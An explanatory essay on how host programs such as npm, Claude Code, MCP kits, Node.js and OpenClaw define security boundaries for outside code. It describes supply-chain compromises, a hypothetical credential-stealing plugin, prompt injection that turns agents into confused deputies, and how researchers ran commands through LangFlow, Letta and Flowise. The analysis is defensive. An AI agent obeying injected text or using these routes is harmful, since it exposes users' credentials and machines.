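# Threat models for software that runs code from trusted sources: plugins, packages and agent tools

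## Programs that run other people's code

Much of the software developers use exists partly to run code its makers did not write. Text editors load extensions, package managers fetch libraries written by strangers, and AI coding agents gain new abilities from files that anyone can publish. A host program is software that loads and runs such code. A trusted source is an author, repository, registry or marketplace whose code the host program runs without treating it as hostile.

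Running other people's code usually works well, and few developers could do their jobs without it. The risk is source compromise, in which a trusted source begins to deliver malicious code. Makers of host programs, security researchers and users disagree about who should deal with it, and much of the disagreement depends on how outside code arrives and what it can do once it runs.

### The kinds of outside code

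A package is a bundle of code with a file that describes it. npm's *About packages and modules* defines a JavaScript package as a file or directory described by a file named package.json. One example is Prettier, a program that rewrites source code in a uniform layout. A registry stores packages under names and version numbers and delivers them on request. The largest for JavaScript is the npm registry, which belongs to the code-hosting company GitHub. npm is also the name of the package manager, the program on the developer's machine that fetches packages.

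A plugin adds features to one host program. Many developers, for example, use GitHub Copilot as a plugin for Visual Studio Code, a Microsoft editor that calls its plugins "extensions". AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out, have plugins too. The commit-commands plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds commands for saving changes to a project's history and proposing them to colleagues.

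Users find plugins through marketplaces. The Visual Studio Marketplace receives, scans and signs extension packages from publishers. A Claude Code marketplace is just a file that lists plugins and where to fetch each one. Anthropic describes it as "a catalog, not a hosted store". Anthropic's own catalog is named claude-plugins-official.

Agent plugins can contain skills, hooks and MCP servers, each of which also works alone. An agent skill is a folder with instructions in ordinary language, sometimes with scripts alongside. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a PDF-processing skill whose instructions are to run a bundled script whenever the user asks for the contents of a PDF. A hook is a command that the agent program runs automatically at a fixed point in its work. One example in Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* runs Prettier on every file that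 the agent edits. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for such connections. For instance, a filesystem server offers a tool for reading files. The agent starts a local MCP server as a process on the user's machine, while a remote one runs on somebody else's computer. "Agent tool" is the general term for any program or service that an agent can call to act.

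### What happens when a developer installs a package

When a developer asks npm to install Prettier, npm looks up the name in the registry, which stores each uploaded release as a compressed archive. It finds the version tagged "latest", gets that version's web address, downloads the archive and unpacks it into a folder of the project. It then does the same for any dependencies, which are the other packages that the package needs, and for their dependencies in turn, so installing one package may bring in code from dozens of authors.

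Some of this code can run before the developer has used any of it. An install script is code in a package that the package manager runs during installation, often to compile a component for the user's machine. npm has three main install scripts, which run in the order preinstall, install, postinstall. For most of its history, npm ran the scripts of every dependency without asking for approval. That changed in July 2026 with version 12. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) explains that dependency scripts now run only if the project explicitly allows them, and that the project keeps its approvals in package.json, which the whole team shares.

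npm 12 also stops fetching dependencies directly from Git repositories unless someone permits it. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), such a dependency could include a configuration file that replaced the Git program, so that the dependency's code ran even when the developer had disabled install scripts.

Neither change affects how a package normally runs. When the developer's program loads a module with "require" or "import", the JavaScript runtime executes the module's code as part of that program. An attacker can therefore leave the install scripts alone and put malicious code in the module itself, where it will run the first time a program loads the module.

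### What happens when a coding agent loads a plugin

The commit-commands plugin goes through more steps to reach a user. Claude Code registers Anthropic's official marketplace the first time someone opens an interactive terminal session. A user who wants a plugin from another marketplace must first add that marketplace. Anybody can create one, and according to Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with plugins*, it requires only a Git repository or web address with a properly formatted catalog file. Each catalog entry gives the plugin's source, which may be a folder next to the catalog or, as in one sample entry in Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*, a separate repository. A marketplace may therefore list a plugin that someone else wrote and stores.

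The install command opens a details pane. According to Anthropic's *Discover plugins*, the pane may show a description of the plugin and, under "Will install", the commands, skills, hooks and servers it adds. For a plugin from a local or custom marketplace, the pane can instead show only that Claude Code will discover the components at installation. The user chooses whether the plugin will be active in every project, for everyone who works in this repository, or only for themselves in this repository. This choice is the trust decision, the act by which a user or administrator lets a source's code run. Claude Code then normally copies the plugin to a folder on the machine and installs any other plugins listed as its dependencies.

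From the next load on, the plugin is part of every session in which it is active. The text that the model reads at each turn lists the plugin's available skills by name and description. Its MCP servers start automatically, as Anthropic's *Plugins reference* notes, and its hooks run whenever their events occur. Nobody has to call the plugin for its code to run. If an agent makes thirty separate edits with a formatting hook in place, the formatter runs thirty times, usually without showing anything on the screen.

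### Whose privileges the code has

Desktop operating systems grant access mainly by user account. When npm, an editor or an agent starts another program, that program normally runs under the user's account, with that user's permissions. A formatter needs to read and write source files, but it can also read the user's saved passwords, cloud credentials and private keys if they are in files the account can open.

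The makers of host programs openly acknowledge that plugins have broad access. Anthropic tells Claude Code users, "What the plugin runs, it runs as you", and warns that hooks can "modify, delete, or access any files your user account can access". In Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor, a component called the extension host runs all extensions with the editor's own permissions, according to *Extension runtime security*. An extension can therefore read and write files, make network requests and start other programs.

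Code that runs under a developer's account also gets unusually broad access. Gumbley and Ryan point out in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that developers need elevated privileges for their work and put components directly into production systems. Code with the same access may be able to change software that other people run.

On developers' machines, added code commonly inherits the host program's privileges, but the host's designers can choose a different arrangement. ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024, ran on the plugin provider's servers and put no code on the user's machine. The model could send only the types of request that the plugin had declared in advance. Li and colleagues observe that the same skill runs in isolation on Anthropic's API but with full local privileges under Claude Code. Claude Code now offers modes that restrict file and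 network access.

### Four parties and what each can see

The author knows what the code is meant to do and can in practice read all of it except much of its dependencies. The author usually does not see the machines the code runs on, and may not notice for some time that someone else is publishing under the same name.

A registry or marketplace can compare releases and watch for odd download patterns, and a registry that manages accounts can also monitor password and email address changes. The Visual Studio Marketplace scans every new version with several antivirus engines and tests extensions in an isolated virtual machine. But no registry can determine an author's intentions or be certain who is using a valid login. A marketplace that only lists addresses where code is hosted has even less information, unless its operator inspects the code at each address.

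The maker of the host program decides how code loads, what a prompt shows, which updates arrive automatically and what limits apply. But it releases the program before most of its plugins exist. Anthropic said in the July 2026 version of *Discover plugins* that it "doesn't control what MCP servers, files, or other software are included in plugins" and cannot verify that they work as intended.

Only the user, or the administrator who sets rules for an organisation's machines, knows what is at stake on a given computer. An administrator can restrict which marketplaces employees may use. Users usually see the code's name, publisher, ratings and description. They can often read the source as well, but that does not reveal whether someone has stolen the author's password.

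One company often has two of these roles. Anthropic makes Claude Code and curates a marketplace for it, Microsoft does both for its editor, and GitHub runs the npm registry and publishes the npm program. The meaning of a statement such as "we cannot vouch for plugins" therefore depends on which role the company is speaking in.

### How a trusted source turns hostile

Some authors are malicious from the start. They publish something useful or familiar-looking, often under a name that resembles a known one, and count on people to install it. Anthropic reserves a list of marketplace names for itself for this reason, and the Visual Studio Marketplace blocks publishers who imitate the names of Microsoft or popular extensions.

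An attacker who steals an honest author's account can exploit users' trust in that author. npm's *Threats and Mitigations* calls account takeover through compromised passwords the most common attack, both on npm and on web services generally. In recent cases described in GitHub's *npm adds preventive account protection for high-impact accounts* (2026), the intruder changes the account's email address, creates a new access token and publishes malicious versions. In response, GitHub freezes publishing for 72 hours after such a change to the accounts behind the most widely used packages.

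Attackers can also subvert the build process, the automated steps that turn source code into a release, without changing the author's source code. In August 2026, Red Hat, a software company that sells tools for securing these steps, warned plugin maintainers that a malicious edit to a workflow file, which holds the instructions for such automation, can by itself leak secrets or trigger a publication. Someone who reviews only the program's source files would miss such an edit.

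Repositories can also change hands. A tired maintainer may pass a project to a volunteer, or sell it, and the new owner may intend to misuse it. This requires no break-in, and the repository keeps its name, its address and the approvals that users gave to the previous owner.

The last route is a poisoned dependency, where an attacker compromises something the trusted code relies on. Visual Studio Code explicitly extends a user's trust in an extension's publisher to the publishers of the extensions it depends on. A remote MCP server is a difficult variant because its operator can change what it returns without a new release of the plugin and therefore, as Red Hat points out, without review in the plugin's repository.

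GitHub reports in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) that it removed more than 500 compromised packages from npm after a single outbreak of self-replicating malware. Li and colleagues cite a February 2026 campaign that compromised at least 1,184 skills in one community marketplace.

### Threat models and the question of responsibility

A threat model is a statement of what a system protects, from whom, and which attackers or failures are out of scope. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the developer promised to prevent. Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability depends on the threat model, because the developer promises to defend only certain lines between levels of privilege, called security boundaries.

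An agent's maker may assume that plugin authors are honest. If a web page can make the agent install a plugin that reads the user's private keys, without the user's approval, the maker has a vulnerability to fix. If a plugin that the user chose to install reads the same keys, the maker may reply that the agent worked as designed. A maker who had promised to keep plugins away from those keys would have to treat the second case as a vulnerability too.

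Which of the five routes must the maker of the host program defend against, and which may it leave to authors, registries and users?

In a hypothetical case, a developer writes a code-formatting plugin for an AI coding agent and maintains it alone in a public repository. A third-party marketplace lists the plugin, and 1,000 developers install it. Its one hook runs a bundled script after each file the agent edits. Then the plugin's author types a password into a fake login page, and the thief who receives it publishes a new release. The script still formats the file, but it also sends any credentials it finds in the user's home folder to a server the thief controls.

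On a machine that receives this release, the script runs at the agent's next edit, and it can read the credentials because the developer can. It still formats the code neatly. The service that hosts the repository has recorded a valid login and an ordinary update, and the marketplace's entry still points to the right address. The agent fetched the plugin from the source its user approved and ran the hook as its documentation describes. The 1,000 developers did decide to trust the plugin, but some of them did so months ago, when the script only formatted code.

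## Trusted code and the security boundary

Security engineers call a part of a system "trusted" if its failure can break the system's security, and "trustworthy" if there is good reason to believe that it will not fail. The formatting plugin became less trustworthy when its author lost the password, but it remained trusted because it could still read the credentials of 1,000 developers.

Engineers can tell from the design alone which parts are trusted, by asking what each part could damage. To learn whether a part is trustworthy, they would have to examine its code, its author and everyone who can get into the author's accounts. A good design therefore has as few trusted parts as possible.

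A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must all behave correctly for the system to stay secure. Microsoft uses the term in its servicing criteria for Windows, the rules for deciding which reported flaws get a security update. It includes administrators, honest or not, and the programs they run in the Windows trusted computing base because an administrator can disable security features and uninstall security updates.

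In his Turing Award lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", published in 1984, Ken Thompson showed how far such a base can extend. He described a compiler with two hidden additions. One inserted a secret password when the compiler built the Unix login program, and the other inserted both additions when it built a new copy of the compiler. Thompson could then delete the additions from the compiler's source code, and any new copy built with the altered compiler would still have them. Reading the source code of both programs would therefore not reveal the secret password.

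Thompson concluded that people cannot fully trust code unless they wrote all of it themselves, and almost nobody has written their own compiler. Anyone writing a threat model therefore has to assume that some parts of the system are sound, and the dispute about plugins and packages is over which parts those should be.

### Security boundaries and safety features

Microsoft promises to defend ten named security boundaries in Windows, which separate levels of privilege, and it states a goal for each. The user boundary, for example, is meant to stop one user from reading or altering another user's code and data without authorisation. The network boundary is meant to stop an unauthorised machine elsewhere on the network from doing the same. By default, Microsoft does not treat any other component as a security boundary.

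By default, Microsoft issues a security update for a reported flaw only if the flaw is severe enough and violates the goal of a security boundary or of a security feature that the company has committed to defending. It may still address other flaws in a later version of Windows.

Windows also has protections that reduce harm but carry no such promise, which Microsoft calls defence-in-depth features. One is User Account Control, which asks for consent before a program makes system-wide changes. Another is Controlled Folder Access, whose stated goal is to protect chosen folders from apps that may be malicious. That goal describes the formatting plugin's case almost exactly, yet Microsoft does not promise to fix bypasses of the feature. Microsoft says these features are limited by design, and that an attacker who bypasses one still needs some other way into the machine.

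Suppose one of the 1,000 developers runs the plugin on Windows. The script opens a credentials file belonging to the account it runs under. It doesn't touch another user's files or the kernel, the core of the operating system, so it crosses none of the ten boundaries. The AppContainer boundary could have stopped it. An AppContainer is a sandbox whose processes can reach code and data outside it only as their granted capabilities allow. If the agent's maker had started the script in an AppContainer without access to the home folder, reading that file would have been a sandbox escape, and Microsoft would intend to fix any Windows flaw that allowed it.

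### The airtight hatchway

Many people who report flaws to Microsoft don't consider which security boundary the attacker crossed. *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (Chen, 2026) discusses a report that an attacker could turn off two Windows security features by changing system settings. This was true, but only an administrator can change those settings, and they exist to let administrators set security policy. Chen compares the report to calling a lock insecure because the door opens from the inside. Such reports are so common that Chen wrote the post before noticing that it duplicated an earlier one.

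The title comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a character trapped in an airlock has thought of a way out that would work only from the other side of the hatchway. *No, You Are Not Getting a CVE for That* (jpluimers, 2025) summarises the principle that a vulnerability gets an attacker from outside the hatchway to the inside. The attacker's actions once inside are not further vulnerabilities.

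Chen has applied the idea to many kinds of report. Microsoft's 2010 post of the same title concerns a program that passes junk data to a Windows function, crashing it in a way an attacker could exploit. The program and the function run at the same security level, so the program gains no privileges it didn't already have. In Microsoft's 2013 post in the series, a file with a particular name in a particular folder forces a reboot. Chen thanked the reporter and promised a fix, but did not call the flaw a vulnerability, because only administrators can write to that folder. A developer can thus accept and fix a bug without considering it a security failure.

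Microsoft's 2018 post in the series describes a case much closer to source compromise. An administrator puts an installer package on a shared network folder and installs it across an organisation using Group Policy, a Windows system for managing many computers at once. An attacker who can write to the folder then replaces the package with a malicious one. Chen files the report under "dubious security vulnerability".

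Although Windows works as designed here, this attacker starts with write access to one folder and ends up running code on every computer that installs the package, which is a large gain in power. The administrator left the hatchway open by letting the wrong people write to the folder. Whether an attacker has gained privileges is a separate question from whether the software's maker broke a promise, and the hatchway metaphor makes it easy to answer only the second.

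### The exclusion argument

Makers of host programs reason in a similar way about plugins and packages. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Outside code runs with the user's privileges.
2. The user chose to run it.
3. An attacker who controls that code can already do whatever the user can do, and so gains nothing from a further flaw in the host program.
4. Malicious behaviour by the code therefore crosses no security boundary, and it is not a vulnerability in the host program.

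An agent uses the stdio channel to exchange messages with a local MCP server that it has started. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* says that "a malicious server already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". The official software kits therefore do not defend the agent and the server against each other on this channel. If a report shows only that one can crash or hang the other, the maintainers want it filed as an ordinary bug.

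On developers' machines, outside code usually runs with the user's privileges, though some hosts confine it. The MCP maintainers still treat a vulnerability report as in scope if an attacker can reach the faulty code over a remote connection or if the flaw leads to a sandbox escape. The stdio channel does not restrict a local server's privileges, so anyone who runs one with reduced privileges has to enforce the restriction themselves.

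Critics can fairly call the premise circular, because the maker gives a plugin every privilege the user has and then cites those privileges to rule the plugin's conduct out of scope. The best reply is that a flaw is a vulnerability only if it breaks a promise the maker made, and the maker never promised to confine plugins. Critics may still be right that the maker should have promised more, but a bug fix cannot provide that. To stop a plugin from reading the user's files, the maker would have to build a sandbox, decide what each plugin may access and probably break many existing plugins.

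**The user's choice.** The premise that users choose the code they run is a weak description of what they actually do. *Blocking Install Scripts Is Not a Silver Bullet*, published by NodeSource, a company that supports Node.js users, notes that install scripts have run even for indirect dependencies, which the developer never directly chose. The users of the formatting plugin meant to install an honest author's release but received one published by a thief. Go's maintainers nevertheless assume in their threat model that anyone familiar with the language understands what they are executing.

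A defender of the argument can reply that choosing a package also means choosing the people it relies on, much as hiring a builder means accepting the builder's subcontractors. Prompting the user about several hundred packages one at a time would not be useful. The defender can also say that the argument doesn't depend on the user making an informed choice, only on the code having entered through something the user did rather than through a flaw in the host program.

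On that reading the premise is easy to test, and makers do accept reports that show it to be false. The makers of OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines, treat loading a plugin without authentication as a boundary bypass. But the narrower premise can show at most that the host program did not admit the code by mistake, not that the user understood the risk. A maker who relies on it therefore has no grounds to claim that the user accepted the consequences.

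The argument that an attacker has nothing more to gain holds for Chen's 2010 case, where the attacker's code and its target had the same privileges. It fails when a flaw gives the attacker greater privileges. For example, if an agent installs its updates through a service that runs as administrator, a plugin that tricks the service into running a command goes from having one user's privileges to controlling the whole computer. The user's decision to install a formatter plugin does not make that acceptable, and a maker who rejected a report of the flaw because "plugins are trusted" would be misapplying the argument.

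The premise also conflates writing malicious code with getting it to run. Someone who publishes a malicious package controls its code, but not a machine that has only downloaded it. If a flaw in the package manager lets the code run during the download, the attacker can then do anything the user can. The claim that there is nothing left to gain is true only once the code is running.

If the premises hold in a given case, the host program has no vulnerability, but its users may still face significant risk. The Node.js project takes the exclusion further than most, yet its guide to security practices notes that some topics outside the threat model are still important threats to applications. A change to that guide describes malicious or compromised dependencies as among the most critical of these threats.

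### The Node.js threat model

Node.js runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and many packages in the npm registry are written to run on it. Node.js' *Security Model Strategy* states that Node.js provides no sandbox and that the code it runs is "trusted to not be malicious". Node.js' *Security* expands on this by listing what the project distrusts and what it trusts. A report can earn a bounty from the project only if the attack does not depend on control of something on the trusted list.

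The Node.js maintainers distrust data that reaches an application over network connections through Node.js, including requests from website visitors and replies from servers the application contacts. They also distrust the contents of files that an application opens through Node.js, and people who can obtain data that Node.js has encrypted. If someone who controls only these things can read or alter protected data, or make the runtime unavailable, Node.js has a vulnerability. Examples include a forged certificate that causes Node.js to accept a false server identity, and request smuggling, in which an attacker exploits an error in how Node.js parses web requests to hide one request inside another.

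Everything else is trusted. The maintainers' examples include the developers who use Node.js, the operating system, the files from which Node.js loads modules, and any connection to its debugger, even from another computer. They also include all the code that Node.js runs, including "all dependencies installed from the npm registry". Any scenario that depends on a malicious third-party module "cannot result in a vulnerability in Node.js".

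The project also trusts whatever an application passes to Node.js functions. If a visitor sends hostile text to a website, the Node.js maintainers are responsible for handling it safely while Node.js receives it and prepares it for the application. If the application then passes the text to a Node.js function without checking it, the application's developer is responsible.

Two attackers could steal customer records from the same online shop in different ways. One sends a malformed request that Node.js parses incorrectly, so the shop's server returns another customer's data. The Node.js maintainers would treat this as a vulnerability, prepare a fix in private and announce it on an agreed date. The other attacker steals a library author's password and publishes a release that copies the records as soon as the shop's program loads it. This exposes the same data, but there is no flaw in Node.js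 for the maintainers to fix.

NodeSource describes one such compromise from September 2025, when a fake npm website tricked a maintainer and attackers published malicious versions of about 18 packages, including the widely used chalk and debug. Together the packages had around 2.6 billion downloads a week. The added code hijacked cryptocurrency transactions. Nothing those packages did on a machine running Node.js counts as a flaw in Node.js under its maintainers' definition. NodeSource calls this arrangement "the contract".

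Such a contract makes technical sense because modules that run in one process share its memory and its access to the system. NodeSource observes that any of them can in principle reach whatever the process can, so a promise to contain one hostile module among hundreds would be hard to keep. Node.js has optional permission limits, but its *Permissions* documentation describes them as a "seat belt" for trusted code that offers no protection against malicious code.

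Under the Node.js policy, a change to the documentation can determine whether an attack counts as a vulnerability. If Node.js loads a configuration file by default, without a request from the user, and the documentation does not mention it, the maintainers regard this as a vulnerability. They may fix it by updating the documentation. Node.js then still loads the file in the same way, but an attack that requires changing the file no longer counts as a vulnerability. This fix helps only people who read the documentation and protect the file.

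In Node Congress' *What is a Vulnerability and What's Not?* (2025), Ulises Gascón, who co-wrote the threat model, explained how such lists divide responsibility by comparing two flaws in web applications. In the first, a developer puts a visitor's text straight into a database query, which is the developer's mistake. In the second, a developer using Express, a web framework for Node.js, set a very high limit on an option for handling incoming data, which let attackers overwhelm the server. The Express maintainers accepted this as a vulnerability because their design decisions had made it possible, even though the developer had chosen the setting. The people who design the options can therefore still be responsible when a user chooses a setting or a plugin.

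### Systems that promise more

Go's maintainers try to keep a package's code from running just because someone has downloaded or built it, which npm did not do for most of its history. *How Go Mitigates Supply Chain Attacks* (Valsorda, 2022) states this as a design goal, whether or not the code is malicious. Go's threat model likewise treats building as safe and free of side effects such as unexpected execution.

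Because Go's maintainers promised that installing a package would not run its code, it is a security failure when this happens. Boost Security Labs' *Don't Go with the flaw*, from a company that sells supply-chain security, mentions two bugs that let malicious code run while Go was installing a package. Each has a CVE number, the public identifier for a known vulnerability (CVE-2023-39320 and CVE-2025-4674). Before npm 12, dependencies routinely ran code during installation, and package authors relied on it. The consequences for the user could be identical, but this was not a bug in npm because its documentation described the behavior.

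Go's promise does not extend to running a package's code. Valsorda concedes that people often fetch code to run it shortly afterwards, so the absence of install scripts may only slow an attacker down. There is also no security boundary within a build, because any package included in a program can define an "init" function, which runs when the program starts. The main benefit is protection from code that never reaches the finished program. For instance, a developer who builds and runs a tool on macOS is safe from a malicious dependency that the tool uses only on Windows. Go's maintainers take nearly the same position as those of Node.js on running programs, and generally do not treat the execution of malicious code in them as a security issue.

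Web browsers must provide much stronger protection, because they run code from any site a person visits. The Windows criteria include a browser boundary, which an unauthorised website must not be able to cross by breaking the rule that keeps different sites' data apart or by tampering with anything protected by the sandbox of Edge, Microsoft's browser. JavaScript that reads a private key from the disk is using an ordinary feature in Node.js, but if a web page did the same in Edge without the user's permission, Microsoft would have a serious vulnerability to fix.

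Browser extensions are less restricted than web pages but more restricted than editor plugins. An extension declares the permissions it needs, such as access to particular sites, and the browser withholds the rest. An extension that read other sites would have broken a security boundary, but one with permission for every site can collect much of what a person does online without breaking any. Visual Studio Code does not restrict its extensions in this way, and Microsoft acknowledges that they have the same permissions as the editor.

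Deno, a competitor of Node.js, applies something like the browser's approach to server programs. According to its promotional material, a program cannot access files or the network until the user grants permission, and the same limits apply to the program's dependencies. The company also advertises that users can run untrusted code "with confidence", so a dependency that read a file without permission would expose a flaw in Deno. The same read would be normal in Node.js with its default settings. Even in Deno, a malicious dependency can misuse any access the user has granted the program.

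A single setting can make the same difference. PyTorch is a widely used machine learning library, and files in its older format for saved models can contain code that runs when someone loads them. PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as shipped with version 2.6, warns that "models are programs" and that running an untrusted model means running untrusted code. An attack through such a model is therefore not a vulnerability in PyTorch. But the loading function has a weights_only option that restricts what a file may contain, and the policy describes loading with this option as secure "to our knowledge".

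That cautious phrase was enough to create a security boundary. OSV's *PyTorch*, an advisory in a public vulnerability database, describes how a researcher showed that a file could execute code even with weights_only switched on. The researcher's case rested on PyTorch's documentation treating the option as safe. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) covers another flaw in the same option, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, that let a crafted file corrupt memory. With the option off, an attacker would have needed neither flaw, because the loader would have run the file's code as part of its normal work.

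PyTorch's policy also shows how much a maker can exclude from its definition of a vulnerability by saying so openly. The library's features for spreading work across computers accept connections from anywhere and run whatever they receive without checks. The maintainers say these features are for internal networks only, and they do not count this behaviour as a vulnerability. If a standard Windows service did this for any machine on the network, it would violate the first boundary on Microsoft's list.

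### Which parts an agent's makers trust

OpenClaw has one of the more detailed security policies for an AI agent. Its central process, the gateway, receives messages and decides which tools the agent may use. The *Security trust model* sets one trust boundary per gateway, for a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them. People who do not trust each other need separate gateways, and preferably separate computers or user accounts.

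Plugins are on the trusted side of this boundary. OpenClaw loads them into the gateway's own process, with the same operating-system privileges as the gateway. OpenClaw's security policy places plugins in the trusted computing base and requires a report to show a boundary bypass, "not only malicious behavior from a trusted-installed plugin". The project also published an advisory, Vulners' *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary*, to clarify that the function plugins use to run commands is inside the boundary. If the formatting plugin had been an OpenClaw plugin, the maintainers would not have treated the thief's release as a vulnerability in OpenClaw.

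The maintainers treat the language model differently. An advisory in OSV describes a flaw that let an agent change the gateway's saved configuration. They rated it high severity because the model "is not a trusted principal", meaning it does not have the operator's authority. Version 2026.4.23 limits the agent to a short list of permitted changes.

OpenClaw's maintainers treat the model at the centre of their product as untrusted but trust plugins, even though strangers may have written them. This is consistent with the technical meaning of "trusted". The model requests configuration changes through the gateway, which can reject them. A plugin runs inside the gateway's process, where the gateway cannot reliably stop it. The maintainers trust plugins because this design cannot confine them, so the label is not evidence that any particular plugin is safe.

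The table compares the main written policies.

| Policy | What is trusted | What the maintainers promise | What they exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, for Windows | Administrators and the programs they run | To defend ten named boundaries, including those between users and around AppContainer sandboxes | Attacks that already require administrator access; by default, bypasses of defence-in-depth features |
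| Node.js | The operating system and all code that Node.js runs, including npm dependencies | Safe handling of network data and file contents | Any scenario that needs a malicious third-party module |
| Go | The local system; the user's understanding of what they run | Building code does not execute it | In general, harm from malicious code that the user runs |
| Model Context Protocol, for its official software kits | The agent and the local server, towards each other | To treat authentication bypasses, token leaks and sandbox escapes as vulnerabilities | Crashes and similar disruption between an agent and its local server |
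| OpenClaw | Authenticated operators and installed plugins | To treat bypasses of authentication, plugin allowlists and sandboxes as vulnerabilities | Malicious behaviour by an installed plugin; hostile users who share a gateway |
| PyTorch, version 2.6 | Models loaded without weights_only; the network used for distributed work | Loading with weights_only is secure, to the maintainers' knowledge | Code in untrusted models; unchecked connections to the distributed features |

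## When trusted code acts on untrusted input

The formatting plugin could be exploited even if nobody had stolen its author's password. Suppose the plugin contains no malicious code, but its script carelessly builds a command line from the name of the file it has to format. A stranger contributes a file with a specially constructed name to a project. When the agent edits that file, the shell, the program that interprets command lines, runs part of the name as a second command. The stranger can then take the same credentials that the thief took.

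After the theft, users have to remove the plugin because it is now malware, while the careless script has an ordinary bug that its author can fix in the next release. The exclusion argument covers only the theft, because it assumes that the attacker already controls code running on the machine. In the script's case, the stranger controlled only a file name.

Reports about AI agents, and the replies to them, often fail to distinguish danger that comes from the code from danger that comes from the input somebody gives it. Anthropic declined to fix two problems that security companies made public in February and April 2026. Both disputes depend heavily on this distinction.

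### Confused deputies

Norm Hardy described the general problem in a 1988 article, "The Confused Deputy". A company offered a compiler on a shared computer and let it write to a system folder so it could record usage statistics. The folder also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. That user had no permission to write to it, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it.

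A confused deputy is a program that has authority from one party and misuses it when prompted by another. Hardy's compiler had the company's permission to write statistics and the user's permission to write output, but when it opened a file, it could not specify which permission it was using. Vetting the compiler's developers would not have helped, because they had done nothing malicious.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) uses "confused deputy" for a narrower problem with logins. Some MCP servers pass requests on to another company's service and identify themselves to it the same way for every client. Once a user has approved access, the service may not ask again. An attacker can then register a new client with the MCP server, get the user to click a link, and use the old approval to gain access. The MCP project therefore requires these servers to ask for consent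 separately for each client.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions into material that a language model will read, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. It works because AI assistants cannot distinguish between instructions and data, as TechRadar's *Claude desktop extension can be hijacked to send out malware* explains. The agent becomes a confused deputy with all of its user's tools. Stanley's *MCP security isn’t inevitable* describes how the security firm Cyata used hostile text to execute code through Anthropic's own Git and filesystem servers. An attacker using this method would only need to control something the agent reads, such as a project's README file, and would not have to break into either server.

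### How an agent starts a local MCP server

An agent starts a local MCP server by running a command. The configuration usually names a program, such as the Python interpreter, and its arguments, such as the file containing the server's code. The official software development kits pass both to the operating system, which starts the program as a new process. The agent and the process then exchange opening messages, and if the process responds correctly, the agent can use the server's tools.

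If the command names a program that deletes files, the operating system runs that too. The opening exchange then fails and the agent reports an error, but the files are already gone. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* calls this order "Execute first, validate second". It is a critical blog post, and its author offers a rival way to secure agents.

No client could fully reverse that order, because a program must be running to answer a message. The opening exchange is also a poor test of safety, since a malicious program can be a valid MCP server. But a client can check the command against a list of permitted ones before running it.

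### The OX Security dispute

OX Security, which sells application security products, published its findings about this mechanism in April 2026. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, the research began with a feature in the program GPT Researcher that let developers configure their own local server. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls the mechanism a "critical, systemic vulnerability at the core" of MCP. The company's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* objects that the kits run commands straight from configuration without checking them or warning the developer.

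OX wanted Anthropic to make developers define the permitted commands, so that users could only choose among them. Failing that, it suggested a setting for developers to declare that a program accepts arbitrary commands. According to flyingpenguin, OX also proposed blocking high-risk programs by default and requiring marketplaces to use signed manifests, files that describe what a server is and does.

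Anthropic declined to change the protocol. In the reply that flyingpenguin quotes, the company calls the behaviour "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and adds, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". OX reports that Anthropic also considers developers responsible for checking input. The makers of LangChain, a framework for building agents, likewise told OX that application authors must check input from untrusted sources. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic did amend its security documentation to recommend caution with stdio after it received OX's initial report.

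Anthropic and the MCP project agree that whoever sets the command can run any program. The project's best practices list arbitrary code execution among the risks of inadequately restricted local servers, but describe the stdio channel itself as "not inherently vulnerable". Cantina, another security vendor, found the blunter statement "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution" in the maintainers' meeting notes of 31 March 2026. The parties disagree about whether the ability to run any program this way is a flaw.

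OX's exposure figures are rough estimates. The company estimates that there are "up to 200,000" vulnerable instances, but it found only about 7,000 servers on the public internet and ran commands on six live services. Its figure of 150 million downloads seems to combine 73 million for the official Python kit with 57 million and 22 million for two projects that depend on it, LiteLLM and FastMCP. Installing a dependent project can also download the kit, so one installation may count twice. More importantly, a copy of the kit exposes its user to outsiders only if the surrounding product lets outsiders influence the command. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, calls the report worth reading but says that its technical finding is narrower than a casual reader might assume from the headline.

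### Products that let outsiders set the command

OX's list of CVEs names ten products, none of them made by Anthropic. Two of the products share a CVE number, so the list contains nine numbers. Three of the ten products had patches when OX published the list.

LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows, is among the clearest cases. Its settings page accepts a command to start a local MCP server, and anyone who can reach the page can get a session token without logging in. LangFlow was designed to run locally, but OX found 915 copies open to the internet. A stranger could run programs on the server hosting any of them. One can blame the people who exposed LangFlow, its makers for not requiring a login, or both, but the MCP kit only ran the command that LangFlow passed to it.

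Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, offered its customers only connections to remote MCP servers. But its own server also accepted requests to connect to local ones, which Letta had evidently not meant to allow. OX's researchers logged in as customers, changed a connection request to specify a local server, and ran commands on Letta's production machines.

The makers of Flowise, another agent builder, tried to guard against this danger by permitting only certain commands and removing special characters from the input. OX bypassed both measures in one step because one of the permitted programs has an option for running any other command.

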